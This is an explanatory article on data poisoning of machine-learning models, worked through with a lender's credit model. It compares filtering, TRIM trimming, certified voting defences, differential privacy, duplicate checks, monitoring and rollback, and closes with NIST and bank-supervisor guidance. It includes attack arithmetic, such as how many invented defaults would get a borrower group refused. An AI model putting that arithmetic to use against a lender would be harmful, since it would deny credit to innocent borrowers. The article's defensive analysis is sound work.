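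The attacker in these experiments had unusual advantages, including knowing the clean data, the training method and the test cases. Koh and colleagues also assumed that nobody would read the records. A person might notice an email whose words don't form sentences, even if its word counts are ordinary enough to pass a filter.

### Whose records does a filter remove?

A filter that discards 5% of each class removes the records of people with unusual histories. If the 6% lender applied one to its 50,000 loans, of which 2,000 ended in default, it would discard the records of 2,400 repaid loans and 100 defaults.

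Suppose 40 of a group of 1,000 recent immigrants defaulted. Most people who repay have long credit histories, so immigrants who repay look unusual among them. Immigrants who default may look much like other defaulters, many of whom also have short histories. If the filter removed 400 of the group's repaid loans and only 2 of its defaults, the group's default rate in the remaining data would rise from 4% to 6.4% (38 of 598 loans). The lender would then refuse the whole group, even though there had been no attack.

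Koh and colleagues tested images and text, so their results can't show how often this would happen to borrowers. A lender could find out by counting the records the filter removes from each group and checking whether those people repaid. It could also have a person review unusual records instead of deleting them, but reviewing 2,500 loans at ten minutes each would take more than 400 hours.

### How TRIM trains on poisoned data

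Jagielski and colleagues proposed TRIM as a defence for linear regression, the kind of model they had used to predict interest rates. TRIM does not decide in advance which records look suspicious. It repeatedly fits a model and leaves out the records that the model fits worst:

1. The lender tells TRIM how many records to treat as poison, and TRIM chooses a random set that leaves out that number.
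2. It fits a model to the chosen set.
3. It calculates the model's error on every record in the file, including those it left out, and keeps the ones with the smallest errors.
4. It fits a new model to these and repeats the third step until the error on the kept records stops changing.

Suppose a lender has eight honest loans with interest rates of 8%, 9%, 9%, 10%, 10%, 11%, 11% and 12%, and two false ones at 20%. Its model predicts the average rate for every loan. If the first random set leaves out the 8% loan and one of the 9% loans, the average of the rest is 12.9%. The two false loans are 7.1 points away from it, further than any honest loan. TRIM drops them, brings back the two honest ones and arrives at 10%, the average of the honest loans.

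The lender has to know that exactly two loans are false. If it tells TRIM to drop only one, the other stays in and the model predicts 11.1%. If it tells TRIM to drop four, TRIM also removes two genuine loans. In practice a lender would have to guess, since anyone who knew exactly how many false records were in the file could probably find them.

### What TRIM's bound promises

Jagielski and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let α be the number of poison records divided by the number of clean ones. Then

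$$\text{MSE}(D_s, \hat{\theta}) \le \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right) L(D_{tr}, \theta^*)$$

On the right, $L(D_{tr}, \theta^*)$ is the loss of a model trained only on the clean data. On the left is the mean squared error of the defended model, $\hat{\theta}$, on $D_s$, a subset of the clean records. For a model without a penalty on large weights, the factor in brackets limits how much the error can grow:

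| Poison records per 100 clean ones (α) | Poisoning rate | Largest growth in error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 1.05 times |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.11 times |
| 20 | 16.7% | 1.25 times |
| 25 | 20% | 1.33 times |
| 50 | 33.3% | 2 times |

The guarantee holds only for the best possible choice of records to keep, and TRIM can end up with a worse one. It also covers only a share 1 − α of the clean records. With 1,000 clean loans and α at 20%, the guarantee covers 800 of them and excludes the other 200, which could all belong to one group of borrowers.

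The measured results were much better than the bound. TRIM kept the error within 1% of the clean model's at poisoning rates of up to 20%. In one test on house prices, the error was 6.4% lower than without poison, perhaps because TRIM also removed some honest outliers. TRIM took 0.02 seconds on the house prices, compared with 15.7 seconds for RONI.

But these were availability attacks, and the attacker had not designed them to beat TRIM. Earlier filters also looked effective until Koh and colleagues built attacks specifically against them.

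Trimming would not help the 6% lender. In a table of default rates, a default in a 4% group lies 96 points from the group's rate, while a repaid loan lies only 4 points from it. Trimming would therefore always remove defaults first, starting with the safest groups, where the gap is largest. A lender that trimmed 22 records would probably lose 22 real defaults from its safest group and keep every invented record.

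Koh and colleagues warn that another defence, penalising large weights more heavily, can make a model more vulnerable. The penalty is meant to stop any single record from changing the model much, but a heavily penalised model can't fit the few poison records closely, so they continue to influence its weights.

### What does a certified defence guarantee?

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that, for a given application, adding up to a stated number of poison records cannot change the decision, whatever the records contain. The lender with the 6% limit already has such a proof for its group with a 4% default rate, because no 21 added loans can push that rate above 6%.

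More complicated models need a special design to guarantee that a limited number of poisoned records can't change a decision. Deep Partition Aggregation, a method NIST lists, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and decides by majority vote. If each record's content alone determines which part it goes to, an added record can change only one model and therefore only one vote. Suppose 101 models vote on an application, with 80 for approval and 21 for refusal. An attacker would have to change 30 votes to get it refused, so the approval is safe against up to 29 added records.

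The drawback is that each model learns from much less data. With 50,000 loans, each of the 101 models would get about 495, of which only 20 or so ended in default.

Splitting the data could even make the 6% lender easier to attack. If it spread its loans over 101 small tables, each would hold about ten loans from the 4% group. About 68 tables would contain none of the group's 40 defaults and would vote to approve. Most of the others would contain one default, a rate of about 10%, and would vote to refuse. An attacker who could add one invented default to each of 18 approving tables would get the group refused, whereas a single undivided table would require 22 invented defaults.

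A certificate also doesn't show that a decision is right. A model that refuses everyone, whatever its training data, has a perfect one.

Differential privacy offers a weaker guarantee. It adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the probability of any outcome by more than a set factor, $e^{\varepsilon}$. For *k* records, the factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With ε at 0.1, one false record can raise a 5% chance of refusal to at most 5.5%, but 22 could raise it to as much as 45%. NIST notes that such models may be less accurate. Small groups would probably lose the most accuracy, because noise that hides one false record can also hide a real pattern in a few dozen loans.

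### Checking for copies before each decision

Just before the model scores an application, Alparslan's duplicate check searches the past loans for one with exactly the same figures. In his experiment, it found every poison record, and it needed no model or threshold to do so.

Without an attack, the defence raised false alarms for 2% of records on average, but the rate varied widely between datasets. It was 29% on a dataset of breast scans and 19% on one about wine, while 3,000 checks on the "credit" dataset produced no false alarms. A lender with millions of past loans would probably get more false alarms than the "credit" test suggests, because more loans mean more chance matches, especially if the file records incomes in broad bands.

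Alparslan treats an alarm as a reason to check the prediction, not as proof of an attack. A lender that refused every applicant with a match would deny people credit because they resemble someone else.

He also points out that the check would miss a false record that only resembles the application, but he did not test how often such records would change a prediction. The lender could widen its search to similar loans, but it would then find many honest defaulters. If 4% of similar borrowers default, about 64% of good applicants will have at least one default among their 25 closest matches.

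A bank can also log the data behind each prediction, which would preserve evidence of a planted loan. Alparslan adds that such a log may deter insiders who know about it. Copying 2,400 past loans for each of 10,000 applications would create 24 million records containing personal data. Saving each version of the table once, and noting which version the model used, would take far less space.

### Finding a wrong decision in time

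Human review of every refusal is too expensive for a lender. Suppose a review costs 15 dollars, and the 400 people wrongly refused from the 4% group are among 4,400 refusals. Reviewing all 4,400 would cost 66,000 dollars to recover 8,000 dollars of profit. Reviewing a random 5% would cost 3,300 dollars and include about 20 of the 400, perhaps enough for a reviewer who can see their full files to notice a pattern.

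Suppose a lender refuses applicants only when two models both reject them, and the models' errors are independent. If each model wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants, the lender refuses only 0.25% of them. But if each model catches 60% of future defaulters, the pair catches only 36%. The lender also has to pay for a second source of data to keep the errors independent.

Comparing approval rates by group before and after each retraining would expose the attack on the 4% group immediately. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, testing all 4,338 groups that Rose and colleagues formed from one census file would produce about 43 false alarms at every retraining. Monitoring by sex or race also requires information that US lenders are generally not allowed to ask for, with exceptions such as mortgages.

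The lender could also randomly approve a few applicants it would otherwise refuse, to collect the repayment records it lacks for refused applicants. If it approved 40 of the 400, about 1.6 would default. The group's recorded default rate would fall from 6.07% to 5.99%, and the lender would approve the group again at the next retraining.

This defence works quickly only because the attacker in the example added the minimum of 22 invented defaults. With 25, it would take about 176 such loans. It also requires lending to people the lender was right to refuse. In a group with an 8% default rate, 40 random approvals would cost the lender about 800 dollars and leave around three people with debts they couldn't pay.

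### Going back to an older model

A company that keeps its old models can switch back within minutes of finding poison, if it knows when the poison arrived. Otherwise it may restore a model trained on the same false records. Dates and sources in the training file help establish when that was, as does what NIST calls poison forensics, tracing a wrong prediction back to the training records that caused it. At the 6% lender, that would mean comparing the group's 62 recorded defaults with the ledger. The search is much harder in a neural network, because every record affects the same parameters.

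A credit model from last year may still work well, but an old malware scanner is dangerous to rely on, because a version from 30 days ago was trained on none of the roughly 17 million malicious files that have appeared since. A security company may therefore prefer to keep the poisoned scanner running with extra checks while it trains a clean one. NIST also lists ways to repair a model, such as removing parts of the network or training it further, though in the road-sign experiment further training weakened the backdoor without removing it.

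Restoring a clean model doesn't undo the decisions the poisoned one made, so the lender has to rerun the old applications and reopen the cases where the two models disagree. To do this, it must know which model version and threshold it used for each application. Keeping applications for years conflicts with the privacy principle of deleting personal data that a company no longer needs.

The two models will also disagree for reasons other than poisoning, such as newer data. Suppose they differ on 600 applications, including the 400 wrongful refusals. Reviewing all 600 at 15 dollars each would cost 9,000 dollars, but the lender would earn only 8,000 dollars even if all 400 people still wanted their loans. A lender that considered only its own profit would leave the refusals in place.

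### What NIST and bank supervisors ask for

NIST's taxonomy is voluntary guidance, and its assessment of the defences is cautious. The table summarises the March 2025 edition.

| Threat | Defences listed | Limits noted |
|---|---|---|
| Availability attack | Monitoring performance, filtering data, training methods such as trimming or voting | Monitoring may find the attack only after training |
| Targeted attack | Access control, data validation, records of origin, differential privacy | Very hard to stop, and privacy methods can reduce accuracy |
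| Backdoor | Filtering data, reconstructing the trigger, inspecting the model, certified defences | Most target image classifiers with fixed triggers, and filters are weaker against stealthy poison |
| Supplier that controls the training code | Inspecting and repairing the model | Still "a critical open problem" |

These limits matter for lenders and security companies because few of their models classify images. Severi and colleagues found that some filters designed for image backdoors failed against their clean-label attack on malware scanners. NIST cites research showing that defenders can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data without making some assumption about the attack. For example, a model may learn that borrowers from one employer always repay, either because an attacker planted those loans or because the employer pays well.

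Bank supervisors address data poisoning mainly through general rules on models and computer systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to protect the integrity of their data, keep backups, test whether they can restore them and report major incidents to their supervisor. Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks that calculate their capital with their own models to keep an inventory of all their models, monitor them in use and have independent staff validate them. In the US, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, recommended independent validation of models in 2000, and guidance from 2011 built on that advice.

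A bank that followed these rules would have much of what it needs to detect and replace a poisoned model, but its backups could also contain the false records. The rules don't set the number of false records a credit model must withstand, and they don't always cover lenders that aren't banks. Their main purpose is to keep banks sound and their services running, so a bank could restore its old model and report the incident without contacting the 400 people it had refused.
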